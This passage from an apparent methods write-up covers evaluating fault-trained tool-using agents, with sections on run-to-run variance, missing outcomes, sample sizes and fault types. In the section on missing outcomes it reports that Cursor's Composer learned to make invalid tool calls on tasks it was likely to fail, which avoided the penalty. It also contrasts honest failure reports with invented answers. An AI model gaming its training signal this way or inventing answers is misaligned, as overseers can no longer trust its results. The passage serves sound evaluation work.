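Such losses aren't inevitable, since Chen, Cai and colleagues reported gains on both standard and noisy benchmarks. The rate of faults in training seems to matter. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3B model trained with random "tool not available" errors kept roughly the same success rate on fault-free tests when up to 5% of training calls failed, but did clearly worse at 10%.

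### Several training runs

Two runs of the same training can produce quite different agents. On the test where the first try always fails, Sakib's three models trained with shared faults scored 78.0%, 62.5% and 76.0%, and their counterparts trained with separate faults scored 70.5%, 72.0% and 63.5%. Shared faults did 9.5 points worse in the second pair and 12.5 points better in the third, so a developer who had only one pair could have reached either conclusion.

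If the runs in each arm vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, a study needs about seven runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference (80% power). In the field, the developer could divide each arm's sessions among the models from its runs, so that the result doesn't depend on one model that happened to turn out well.

The developer should also fix the main measure in advance. Sakib registered a criterion for the learning curve that required an average advantage of at least 0.03 for shared faults and a positive difference in every pair of runs. The average advantage was 0.037, but the difference in one pair was −0.002, so the result did not meet the criterion. On final success with familiar faults, shared faults were ahead in all three pairs, by an average of 5.1 points. Without the registration, Sakib could easily have presented only the final success result.

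### Missing outcomes and faulted sessions

Leaving out sessions that crash or end without a clear result can favour an agent that breaks down on hard tasks. Cursor had a similar problem when training Composer. It discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty.

Gupta instead calculates the smallest and largest differences that the missing results could produce. For GPT-4.1, 28 of 216 pairs lacked a known result. The observed difference was +1.06 points, but the difference across all pairs could have been anywhere from −4.63 to +11.11. These bounds account only for missing data, not chance variation. Even a small share of missing results can make it unclear whether there was a gain of realistic size. If the known success rates are 26% and 31%, and 5% of results are missing in each arm, the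 bounds run from about −0.3 to +9.8 points.

Choosing which sessions to compare can introduce another bias. In 23 pairs in Gupta's data, only one agent received a message and the results differed. The agent without the message won all 23. The message can't explain this, because an agent received it only after leaving something undone. Likewise, an agent that makes more calls will encounter more faults, so the sessions in which each agent encountered a fault may not be comparable.

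The developer can avoid this by selecting sessions from the services' own records. For example, the study could include every session that needed the booking service during an outage, whether or not the agent called it. Comparing all sessions would also be fair, but a 5-point gain in 3% of sessions is only 0.15 points overall. If about 63% of all sessions succeed, detecting that difference would take around 1.6 million sessions per arm.

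A field study should count duplicate bookings and other damage as well as successes. It should also separate honest reports of failure from invented answers because, as Kaynar and colleagues point out, others can recover from a reported failure but not from an invented answer that nobody notices.

### How many sessions

Suppose the agent trained without faults succeeds in 26% of faulted sessions, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 31%. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of faulted sessions needed in each arm is

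$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\,[0.26 \times 0.74 + 0.31 \times 0.69]}{(0.31 - 0.26)^2} \approx 1{,}280$$

If faults occur in 3% of sessions, each arm needs about 42,500 sessions. A larger gain would take fewer sessions to detect. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues measured a rise from 20.1% to 26.4% in their simulated shop, and a field study could detect the same rise with about 23,400 sessions per arm, of which about 700 would have a fault.

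The 3% is an assumption, and the figure varies between deployments. Aident AI's *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal* reports 910 failures, or 22%, among actions that agents ran through the company's service over 13 days in August 2026. This figure comes from one vendor and counts calls, not sessions. But if a fifth of sessions met a fault, each arm would need only about 6,400 sessions.

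The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but one outage can affect hundreds of them at once. If the developer switches agents from day to day, an outage may affect only one agent. Assigning sessions to agents individually spreads each outage across both arms.

### How many types of fault

For a claim about unseen types of fault, the types are the sample, so adding sessions doesn't help. The nine gains that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues attribute to training illustrate how much types can vary, with an average of 6.7 points and a standard deviation of 3.7. The 95% interval for the average is

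$$6.7 \pm 2.306 \times \frac{3.7}{\sqrt{9}} \approx 6.7 \pm 2.9$$

where 2.306 is the multiplier for nine observations. With three types and the same spread, the multiplier rises to 4.303 and the interval to about ±9 points, too wide to exclude harm. About 16 types would narrow it to ±2.

All nine fault types were in the training, so the example shows only how much the gain varied across those types. It doesn't show how large the gain would be on types left out of training, where it could also vary more. The agents also had the recovery memory in their instructions, and part of the spread is measurement noise. The interval treats the types as a random draw from the faults of interest, but the researchers chose them.

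Even if the average gain is positive, training may harm performance on some types of failure. If the nine gains were a fair sample, the gain on another type could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 16 points.

The same issue affects Gupta's result for GPT-4o mini. An exploratory test that treats the nine tasks as independent gives a p-value of 0.016, which most researchers would call significant. But the tasks come from three incident families, and grouping by family raises the p-value to 0.25. With three groups, 0.25 is the lowest p-value this test can give, however many times the agent runs each task.

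### Interpreting the results

The table applies only if the study has enough training runs, sessions and fault types to distinguish a real gain from noise. A gain is an improvement over the agent trained without faults.

| Result | Memorization | Fixed reaction | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on familiar faults that vanishes when the wording changes | Likely | Unlikely, unless the old wording triggers it | No evidence |
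| Gain that vanishes when the timing or number of faults changes | Likely, of the injector's pattern | Possible, such as always trying three times | No evidence |
| Gain on omitted types that clear on retry, but not on those that persist | Can't explain it | Likely | No evidence |
| Gain that a neutral reminder matches | Unlikely | Likely, a habit of continuing | No evidence |
| Gain on omitted silent faults, with extra checks after every call | Unlikely | Likely, a habit of checking | Possible, but not needed to explain it |
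| Gain on omitted types that need different responses, with few false alarms | Can't explain it | Unlikely | Likely |
| Gain under faults, but a loss on fault-free tasks | Possible | Possible, if the agent treats normal results as faults | Doubtful |
| Gain on omitted injected types, but none in the field, where training on real traces does help | Possible, of patterns shared across injected faults | Possible, if it suits only injected faults | Doubtful for real faults |
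| Field gain only on faults that clear on retry | Unlikely | Enough to explain it | Not needed to explain it |
| Field gain on persistent and silent faults too, with few false alarms | Unlikely | Unlikely | Strongest support |
| No gain in any arm, including training on real traces | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
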